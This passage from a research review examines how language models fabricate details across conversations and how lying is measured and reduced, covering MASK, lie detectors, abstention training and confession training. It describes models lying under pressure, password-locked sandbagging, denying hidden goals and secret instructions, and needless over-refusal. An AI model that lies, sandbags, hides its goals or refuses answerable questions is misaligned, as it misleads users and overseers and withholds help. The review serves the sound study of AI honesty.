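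In programming, the fabrication rate fell from turn to turn. If a model's own errors in the context were enough to increase fabrication, the rate should have risen there too. Fan and colleagues point out that programming conversations start with a broad request, such as building an application, and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less to invent. The follow-ups about law and medicine may instead have moved towards details that fewer documents mention. Because the questions changed as the conversations went on, the benchmark can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of harder questions.

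The simulated user also never rejected an answer as too vague, but its follow-ups could repeat a model's false claim as if it were established. If a user asks how deep the fourteen wells were, for example, both the model and the user have now stated the invented number. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that false premises and repeated wrong answers strengthen the model's association with the false answer.

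In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure real papers and artworks and about invented ones, using the same wording for both. Models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. This supports the prediction that half-known names are riskier than unknown ones, and the test covers more models than the comparison of Karpathy and Batson. The wells paper would count as an obscure item. Models also abstained much more in this test than in the long answers, where the instructions demanded citations.

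### The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, designed a conversation that asks for progressively more specific information. The tested model first receives a reference text on a concept, cut off after 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its length. GPT-5.1 then interviews it over five turns:

1. Explain the central idea.
2. Give a concrete example.
3. Give a verifiable detail, such as a date, name or location.
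4. Comment on the view of an expert, who is invented.
5. Answer a follow-up about the previous reply.

One of the invented experts is Professor Eleanor Vance of the "Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology". Other traps use the "1887 Copenhagen Accords" or the "Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics. If the model accepts the invention at the fourth turn, the fifth turn tests whether it will add more details.

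Baxi ran the test on nine models and eight concepts, including natural selection, Impressionism and Newton's second law. Three language models scored each reply for factual accuracy and, separately, for relevance and coherence. In 18% of conversations, the accuracy score at the fourth turn was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the test's overall index, where a higher score is meant to be better, and the share of each model's replies that were coherent but inaccurate.

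| Model | Index | Coherent but inaccurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 0.914 | 14.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.911 | 17.0% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.752 | 10.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.659 | 23.0% |
| o3 | 0.628 | 14.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.545 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.510 | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.468 | 1.5% |

The two columns give nearly opposite rankings. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the worst index and the fewest fluent errors, because of how Baxi calculates the index:

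index = (H × C) / (F + 1 − S)

H is the largest cut to the reference text at which the model stays accurate, and C is its average coherence across the cuts. F is its accuracy when its replies are incoherent, and S is its coherence when its replies are at least slightly accurate. F is in the denominator, so greater accuracy in incoherent replies lowers the index. GPT-5 has H = 1, C = 0.690, F = 0.982 and S = 0.690, which gives an index of 0.534. With o4-mini's F of 0.831, GPT-5's index would have been 0.605.

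Baxi reports that rejecting the invented expert strongly predicts a good index, citing a correlation of −0.817 between the index and accuracy at the fourth turn. But a negative correlation means that models that were more accurate about the invented expert tended to have lower indices. The paper also applies its labels inconsistently, calling GPT-5 "brittle" although it reserves that label for scores of 0.30 or less. The share of fluent errors is therefore a better guide to fabrication than the index, though it covers all five turns, not just the fourth.

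Baxi acknowledges that no human checked the three judges, that some invented experts may be easier to spot than others, and that nine models are too few for firm conclusions about model size. A model that discusses Professor Vance's thesis may also only be going along with the user's premise. Because the test uses familiar concepts such as Impressionism, which every model's training data covers at length, a model can truthfully give a date or a name when asked. The test therefore covers details that the user invents, but provides little evidence about what a model invents when it has run out of facts.

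### Does repeated rejection make it worse?

Varga proposes that models fabricate more when a user keeps rejecting their answers as inadequate. Varga's study of links about Hungarian companies did not test this, because it asked each question only once. Under the proposal, preference training has taught the model to respond to criticism with something more specific. Each rejection also implies that a better answer exists, which makes the model less likely to say "I don't know". Eventually the user asks for more than the model has learned, but it keeps supplying specifics.

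The hypothesis predicts that fabrication will change little after one or two rejections and rise steeply at the third to fifth, or sooner for questions about regulation. Varga hasn't measured this, although the paper's abstract presents the escalation as an identified effect. The only support for the timing is a remark that "operators report" such a change, and Varga doesn't say who the operators are or how many conversations they saw. Varga suggests testing the prediction with zero to five rejections and checking the sources at every step.

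No published study appears to have both varied the number of rejections and checked every detail in the replies. *TRUTH DECAY* used up to seven follow-ups, but its questions were multiple-choice, so the models never had to supply details themselves.

To users, a model could also seem to jump from "I don't know" to a specific answer even if rejection had no effect on it. Suppose a model invents a specific answer 20% of the time and otherwise says it doesn't know, whatever has happened earlier in the conversation. The user rejects every "I don't know" and stops at the first specific answer.

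| Rejections so far | Chance that the next reply is invented | Chance that the user has an invented answer after that reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 20% | 59% |
| 5 | 20% | 74% |

By the fifth rejection, three out of four users have an invented answer, simply because they discarded the honest ones. An experiment would have to show the middle column rising to support Varga's hypothesis, but the last column matters more in practice. Varga warns that automated systems that reject poorly sourced answers and ask again could increase fabrication. On these figures, they would do so even if the hypothesis is wrong.

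Rejecting an answer might also make the model repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models that operate software by writing commands could become more likely to write a command again after seeing it fail. When the error message quoted the failed command, so that it appeared twice in the context, the probability of repeating it roughly doubled. Telling the model not to repeat the command didn't help, and naming the argument it should have used made no measurable difference. The study tested commands rather than facts about a paper, and larger models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that rejecting an answer always produces a new one.

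### Four questions about the wells paper

Suppose the user asks about the wells paper, then asks for evidence, then measurements, and finally a quotation. As before, the model has a good deal of information about the Bronze Age but only the title of the paper.

| Request | Escalating reply | What the model could know | Honest reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The paper's argument | A falling water table forced the villagers to leave | The topic, from the title, and common explanations for abandoned villages | It doesn't know the paper. It can say what the title suggests, as a guess, and ask for the abstract |
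| The evidence | Fourteen excavated wells, the later ones deeper | What kinds of evidence archaeologists usually get from wells | It doesn't know, and its earlier summary was a guess |
| Depths and dating method | From 4 to 9 metres, with radiocarbon dates from the timber linings | That radiocarbon dating of timber is common | It has no measurements from this paper, and the number of wells was invented too |
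| "Still too vague": a quotation with a page number | A sentence about the deepening wells, on page 212 | How such a sentence would normally read | It can't quote the paper, and none of the earlier details came from it |

Each honest reply after the first assumes that the model has already given the escalating replies from earlier turns. Honest replies get harder to produce because the model has more to retract each time. At the first turn, it only has to say that it doesn't know the paper. By the fourth, it has to retract three replies that the user may have already copied into their notes.

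Each invented detail also fits the previous one. Deeper wells fit a falling water table, and the quotation fits the deeper wells. A user who checks the answers against each other will find them consistent, but this is no evidence that they are true, because the model produced each one with the earlier ones in its context.

The account as a whole becomes less likely to be true as it grows. Suppose the water-table explanation has a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, suppose there is a 5% chance that the paper describes exactly fourteen wells, and if that is also right, a 2% chance that the depths are correct. All three are then right with probability

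0.30 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000, before the quotation is added. Meanwhile, a reader who takes precise figures as a sign that someone has read the paper will find the account more convincing at every step.

### Separating training from conversation

Post-training could cause this behaviour by rewarding specifics, but so could the conversation itself, because even a base model might continue a transcript full of specifics with more of them. The comparison of Tülu 3's training stages used single requests. Researchers could separate the two causes by repeating it with whole conversations, giving the model from each stage the same transcripts.

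The researchers would need several hundred obscure papers that they have in full, so that they could check every detail. They would write each conversation as plain text that a base model could continue, perhaps as an interview with a librarian. The last question would always be the same, such as how the archaeologists dated the wells, but the earlier part of the transcript would vary:

- nothing, so that the question stands alone
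- invented answers to earlier questions
- true answers of the same length, taken from the paper
- honest admissions that the speaker doesn't know the paper

The result would be the share of final replies that give a detail with no basis in the paper. These figures are made up to show how to read it:

| Model | Question alone | After invented answers | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
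| After post-training | 40% | 85% | 45 points |

Here, post-training makes the model more cautious when the question stands alone, but a transcript of invented answers removes almost all of that caution. The base model's increase is the effect of the conversation without any assistant training. The trained model's increase is 25 points larger, although the base model also had less room to rise. Measured in odds, which account for this, the increase is about 3.9-fold for the base model and 8.5-fold for the trained one.

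Using true answers as the earlier replies would test whether errors cause the later fabrication. If fabrication rose just as much after true answers, the cause would be a transcript in which the speaker always has an answer, rather than the earlier errors. Using admissions of ignorance would test whether one honest reply makes the next more likely.

To test Varga's hypothesis, the researchers could then let each model write its own replies and follow each with zero to five rejections or, for comparison, the same number of neutral requests to continue. They would have to record how often models invent a detail for the first time at each step. If that rate rose after rejections but not after neutral requests, and the rise was larger at later training stages, the cause would be how post-training teaches models to respond to criticism.

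## Whether the model knows that what it says is false

A model that invents the number of wells in a paper may be in one of three situations, each of which needs a different remedy. It may have no information about the number. It may have learned the right number and stated another, which is the only one of the three that is a lie. Or it may be somewhere in between, where what it says hardly depends on what it has learned, which Frankfurt called bullshit.

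| | What the model has | Example | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | No answer, and no internal sign that it lacks one | The paper's title resembles ones it knows, so it treats the paper as familiar | Giving it the paper |
| Indifference | An internal sign that it lacks the answer, which hardly affects what it writes | It registers the title as unfamiliar but still writes "fourteen" | Training it to act on that sign |
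| Lie | A different answer | It has learned that there were nine wells, but says fourteen | Removing the reason to say fourteen, or training it to state what it has learned |

An invented answer also implies that the model has information about the paper. A model that doesn't have the true number can still have an internal state that contradicts this claim. For example, Galeone and colleagues' classifier perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones using the internal state of a model that then made up answers about most of the invented names. Testing only for a hidden true answer could therefore miss this kind of dishonesty.

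### How MASK separates lies from errors

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a false statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the same model says under neutral conditions. Their test has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). It works in three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief.
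2. In a separate conversation, they give the model a reason to say something false. They might, for instance, have it write publicity for a campaign that needs the poverty rate to look lower.
3. A language model extracts the value stated in each reply, and a program compares them. If the value under pressure differs from the belief, the model lied. If the belief differs from the truth, the model was inaccurate.

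If the model evades the question under pressure, or its neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record neither a lie nor an honest answer.

The paper reports results for about 30 models. In this selection, the "neither" column is calculated from the two before it, and accuracy refers to the model's neutral answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accuracy |
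| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

These rates come from one attempt per example. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples.

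Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The lower honesty scores are partly due to the scoring method. The score is 100% minus the share of lies, and small models often have no belief about these propositions to contradict. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B therefore scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%, even though Claude gave more than three times as many honest answers.

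Ren and colleagues checked for this by leaving out examples where the model had no consistent belief. The correlation was still negative but weaker, and it disappeared when they scored honesty over ten attempts. There is good evidence that the larger of these models were no more honest than the smaller ones, but weaker evidence that they were less honest.

The labels seem reasonably reliable. They agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its last statement had been true, its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

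### Scores of newer models

Recent Claude models score much higher on MASK than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports a rate in the same range for a later model. These are Anthropic's own results, and 1,000 of the benchmark's examples are public, so some of the gain may come from differences in testing or from familiarity with the examples. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, keeps a leaderboard based on a private set of examples.

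A high MASK score doesn't mean that a model rarely fabricates. Mythos Preview's honesty rate was only 80.0% on a test where the model has to reject false premises. That test is closer than MASK to a question that wrongly presupposes an answer. Anthropic's system card also lists factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations" separately from MASK. Input hallucinations include inventing the contents of a missing document, such as an attachment that never loaded.

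In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Such an answer could still be the model's best guess, in which case MASK would not count it as a lie, even though the model misrepresented how sure it was.

### Pressure from a role and pressure from a user

Most of the pressure in MASK comes from instructions and roles. The prompts are of six kinds:

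- a role or situation that gives the model a reason to deny a widely known fact
- facts supplied privately in the system prompt, with encouragement to tell the user something else
- a request to confirm a falsehood the model has already told
- a request that invites false statistics
- a draft containing falsehoods for the model to continue
- a request for disinformation

The situation is different when a user says "That doesn't sound right", because the model has no employer to protect and the user's doubt may be evidence that the answer is wrong. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because these could change the model's belief instead of making it lie. Of their six kinds of prompt, the closest to a user's challenge asks the model to confirm an earlier falsehood, but the model is still playing the role in which it told that falsehood.

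The false statistics also differ from the fourteen wells because MASK counts an invented figure as a lie only if the model consistently gives a different figure in neutral conditions. MASK would record no belief, and therefore no lie, for the chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation. The benchmark therefore covers false claims about facts the model has learned, but not most invented details about unfamiliar sources.

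A version of MASK could test the second, implied claim instead. Researchers would ask the model in neutral terms whether it has reliable information about a paper, then ask it in another conversation what the paper found. If the model answered no and then supplied findings, it would contradict itself. But the test would have to account for models that misjudge their own knowledge, since Gemma leaned towards claiming to know even names it didn't know.

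### Getting a model to state what it has learned

If a model has the true answer, asking differently may be enough to obtain it. A system prompt requesting honesty raised the honesty scores of two old Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points in Ren and colleagues' tests. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried many more methods at Anthropic, using five settings:

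| Setting | False or concealing behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful purpose | Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question wrongly when the user hints at a harmful aim |
| Password | A model trained to do mathematics well only when the prompt contains a password gives wrong answers without it |
| Secret instruction | A model follows an encrypted instruction but denies having one |
| Hidden goal | A model trained to exploit the biases of reward models denies doing so |
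| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 makes false claims about facts it knows |

The researchers did not train on examples from these settings. The most effective training used unrelated conversations in which an assistant admits that it was instructed to deceive or that it lied earlier. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt to be completely honest raised it to 65%. The training conversations contained no answers to the test questions, so the models must already have had the information they now stated.

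By the same reasoning, honesty training of this kind can get the model to give the number of wells only if the model learned it. If it didn't, the best it can do is admit that it doesn't know the paper, and none of the five settings tested for that.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their own statements were false. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest statement, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple questioning scored 0.82 on average, and questioning a model after honesty training scored 0.88. Quoting the conversation back to the model as a transcript worked better than asking a follow-up question in the same chat, such as "Did you make that up?"

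Their definition of a lie is broader than the everyday one. It requires no intent to deceive and includes statements a model makes in momentary confusion but would normally treat as false. GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 = 9,677 would probably count as a lie, since GPT-4 rejected most such claims in a new conversation. The composer's false death date would not count, because the model had learned it as true. An invented number of wells would not count either, unless the model would label it false when asked again.

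### Lie detectors

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to train detectors on a much larger collection of lies. They gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families across 12 settings. Their basic procedure resembled MASK's, asking a question neutrally and then again under pressure. The settings included making false claims about known facts, pretending to lack an ability, giving in to a user's opinion, and giving a false explanation for an answer.

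The researchers first labelled answers partly by whether they had changed under pressure. They then gave GPT-5 the correct answers and other background information and had it review the labels, and about 25% of them changed. In cases where a model seemed to favour its own earlier output, 46% of the labels changed. Many answers had changed at random, since adding a sentence to a question can alter a reply in either direction.

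The researchers trained models from the Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without this training. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with lies told in a role. The models had apparently learned to recognize each setting rather than a general sign of lying.

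Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so this high score partly measures how closely Qwen3-235B's judgements match GPT-5's. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the kind of lie, with at most ten examples of each kind.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the detectors' failure on new kinds of lie:

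- *The model can't observe why it gave an answer.* In one setting, a star marked the right option in the example questions. When the researchers put the star on a wrong option, a model would choose it and then justify the choice from the subject matter. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star's effect, the model isn't concealing anything.
- *Some of the behaviour is a reflex.* A model with little confidence in its answer may switch because of how the user phrased a message, with no representation of misleading anyone.
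- *The role may change the belief.* A model playing a drug company's spokesperson may blame a recall on packaging because, within that role, it treats this as true.

The first explanation could also apply to some of the escalation described earlier. A model asked how it knows about the fourteen wells may have only the text of its earlier reply to go on, and no record that it guessed. Its account of reading the paper would still be false, but asking it to confess would not reveal where the number came from.

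However, the labelling rules exclude most fabrication about unfamiliar sources. They list "fabrication" as a form of lying, but they don't count honest mistakes as lies, and they require the judge to prefer "not lie" when a claim is unsupported but nothing contradicts it. An invented number of wells would usually be labelled "not lie", so the detectors' scores don't indicate how well they would catch one.

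### Whether there is a true answer to find

Some evidence suggests that when a model says something false about an obscure subject, it often doesn't know the right answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, when the tuned Mistral-7B was nearly certain of a wrong answer about a less familiar name, the right answer was rarely a close second. This isn't conclusive, because a model could store a fact in a form that doesn't affect its next word. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a model could encode the correct answer internally while giving a wrong one.

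Researchers look for signs that a model knows a statement is false by using probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal state. A probe may miss this information even when the model has it. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on lies Claude Haiku 3.5 was instructed to tell, then tested it on lies the model told in role-play. It reached an AUROC of only 0.70, whereas an earlier study had reached 0.96 with a similar method in another model. Wang and colleagues' best probe on this test reached only 0.82, even though the model presumably knew the facts it was lying about.

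Tran tested what makes a model correct itself. He put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which got 119 right, and then varied the user's second message.

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects, naming no other answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
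| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(At least 80% of the 15 right answers lost in the fourth row are scoring errors.)

Asking Qwen again produced no right answers to these 81 questions, nor did starting a new chat. If the model had been withholding the right answers, one might expect asking again to bring out some of them. The new-chat result is weak evidence, though, because the model always chose its most probable next token and so would tend to repeat its first answer. Tran also didn't try asking the model to reason step by step.

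The corrections don't show that the model recognised the right answer when it saw it. It adopted a plainly stated right answer on 70% of the questions it had got wrong, but it also adopted a plainly stated wrong answer on 65% of those it had got right. When the user also objected, the figures were 80% and 25%, so the model may have recognised some right answers, or it may just have been less sure of the answers it had got wrong.

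The model had some information about its own ignorance, though the signal was weak. When Tran let it abstain, it abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice, but also on 62% of those it had got right twice. These errors look more like ignorance than lies, and the signal could help the model decide when to abstain.

### Does a model have one belief in a conversation?

MASK assumes that a model's neutral answers reveal a stable belief. Tran tested a related assumption, that different measures of confidence reveal the same underlying state. He used four:

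- the confidence the model states as a number
- token confidence
- a probe trained to tell right first answers from wrong ones and then left unchanged
- P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true

The table shows the average change in each, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the user's second message to Qwen2.5-7B.

| User's second message | Stated | Token | Probe | P(True) |
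| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees with the model | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

A researcher could reach opposite conclusions about calibration from the same conversations, depending on how they measured confidence. After the user pushed a wrong answer, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence but rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for token confidence. The probe seemed to detect truth on first answers, but its score also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it seems to have tracked whichever answer the model kept.

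Tran concludes that these measures can't all estimate a single confidence. This conclusion is a good reason not to substitute one measure for another, but it doesn't show that the model has no stable judgement. Stated confidence could fall because the conversation has gone on longer, and token confidence could rise because repeating a phrase is easy, while some underlying judgement stays the same.

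P(True) is the best candidate for such a judgement. It separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well before and after the user pushed a wrong answer (AUROC 0.85 and 0.86). In the 30 cases where Qwen gave up a right answer under this pressure, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the new answers averaged at most about 0.15. The model therefore adopted answers that it rated as probably false. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, yielding in this way is closer to lying than to ignorance.

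This is a small result from one 7-billion-parameter model. Tran's preregistered hypotheses failed or were inconclusive, and he describes the comparison of the four measures as exploratory. On most of the other models he tested, the probe's rise on repeated errors did not hold up on questions outside the probe's training data. If the P(True) result holds in larger models, asking a model to rate its latest answer could expose yielding even where asking it to answer again would not. This would help less with the invented figure of fourteen wells, because a model with no information about the paper has no better number to compare it with.

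## What reduces confident fabrication, and what it costs

No remedy can make a model recall a fact it never learned. If a user asks about a paper like the one on the wells, the best a model can do is admit that it doesn't know the paper, or read the text if somebody supplies it. Most remedies are meant to make the model admit ignorance, and their main drawback is that it also declines questions it could have answered.

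### Penalising wrong answers in training

Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining when a grader gives no credit for either a wrong answer or an abstention, but they didn't test whether penalizing wrong answers changes a trained model. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TruthRL* by rewarding a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

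The training used GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with its group's average. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the abstentions score above the average and become more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, an abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely. A two-way reward, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, can't train a model to abstain rather than answer wrongly, because both earn −1.

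The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
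| TruthRL's three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The three-way reward removed more than half of the wrong answers and lost about one right answer per hundred questions. It produced nearly six fewer right answers per hundred than the two-way reward. The second row also fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages guessing.

R-Tuning is an older method that fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. The researchers used it on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained about as often as the TruthRL model but gave far fewer right answers, so more of its abstentions were needless. On school mathematics, which was not in the training data, the R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. The original model got 83.0% right and the TruthRL model 84.6%.

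Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. These results are for one question set, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it further to +0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of right ones. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

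These results all come from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answering short questions. They are good evidence that a penalty can teach models to abstain, but they don't show that the models would still abstain in a long conversation in which the user keeps asking for detail.

### How abstention training goes wrong

A three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain on questions it could have learned to answer. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training. Suppose a model gets a question right on one attempt in ten. A group of eight attempts contains no right answer 43% of the time, and in such a group any abstention earns a higher reward than every wrong answer. The model may therefore learn to abstain before it has produced the right answers that further training could have reinforced.

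Models that search for information have another reason to give up, since refusing takes much less work than a multi-step search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal" and proposes a smaller reward for refusing questions that the model is more likely to answer correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

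Even successful training fixes the model's caution in advance, because the size of the penalty for wrong answers determines how sure the model must be before answering is worth the risk. A medical service and a pub quiz need different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one approach that trains a separate model for each penalty size, and proposes a method with an adjustable confidence target instead.

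*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) doubts that changing the incentive gives developers much control, citing studies in which models trained under different incentives answered at similar rates. It recommends training the model normally and using a separate confidence estimator to decide which answers to withhold. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, however, the abstention rate more than doubled between the lowest and highest rewards.

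Reducing fabrication can lead to many needless refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites the HalluLens test, in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers on one task but refused 56.77% of the questions that had answers. A refusal is less of a problem if it helps the user continue. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain and to identify what was missing from the question, and reports that the model still did well on answerable questions. For the wells paper, that kind of reply would ask for the abstract.

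### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could instead give its best guess and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained for this with a method they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals

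p − p(1 − p) = p²

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is right. If that probability is 60%, reporting 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20.

If training had used the logarithmic score, another standard measure, it would have favoured deliberate mistakes when the model's answer had a 0.6 chance of being correct. Reporting that confidence honestly would have earned −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would have earned 0.

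Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with up to ten paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. They compared RLCR with ordinary training on a reward of 1 or 0. The last two columns show averages across six other sets of questions. ECE is the expected calibration error of the stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
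| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar kinds of question and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On other kinds, it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

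Its replies were also longer, averaging 249 tokens against 92, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without the analysis, replies fell to 113 tokens and the ECE rose to 0.09. Adding a short stage of supervised examples to a version trained on mathematics gave the best calibration, but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% for RLCR alone to 43.8%.

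RLCR trains a model to give a confidence score with each answer, but the trained model still got about 38% of the original questions wrong. Users benefit only if they see the score and act on it, or if the developer has the system withhold answers that score below a threshold.

### Capping the margin in DPO

*The Alignment Paradox* proposes a cap on the scaled margin βΔ in DPO. The usual loss always rewards a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses, but beyond the cap, widening it no longer lowers the loss. The cap is 3.8 when the starting model is certain of its next token and falls to as little as 1.4 when it is very uncertain, so it restrains training most where the model is least likely to have learned the fact.

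They trained Mistral-7B with and without the cap for up to ten passes through the same preference pairs, and counted near-certain errors:

| Passes | Standard DPO | Capped DPO | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 35.3% comes from the eighth pass, when standard DPO had made the model much worse. The model had 1,615 near-certain errors before this training, and eight capped passes reduced that total by only 56. Stopping standard DPO after one pass would have left 1,630. In single-pass training from four different starting models, the cap reduced near-certain errors by 2.4% to 10.8%.

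The cap did not clearly lower scores on the researchers' tests of knowledge and reasoning. But calibration still got worse, with the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.279 after one capped pass to 0.363 after ten. The cap also applies only to DPO, and more than half of the increase in near-certain errors in Tülu 3 came from other stages.

### Training models to confess

A developer can also train the model to report faults in its answer afterwards, without trying to change the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and report any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect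 the reward for the answer, so hiding a fault doesn't increase the model's reward.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess would be 8.8% if it broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. OpenAI reports that the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, which suggests that this share was low.

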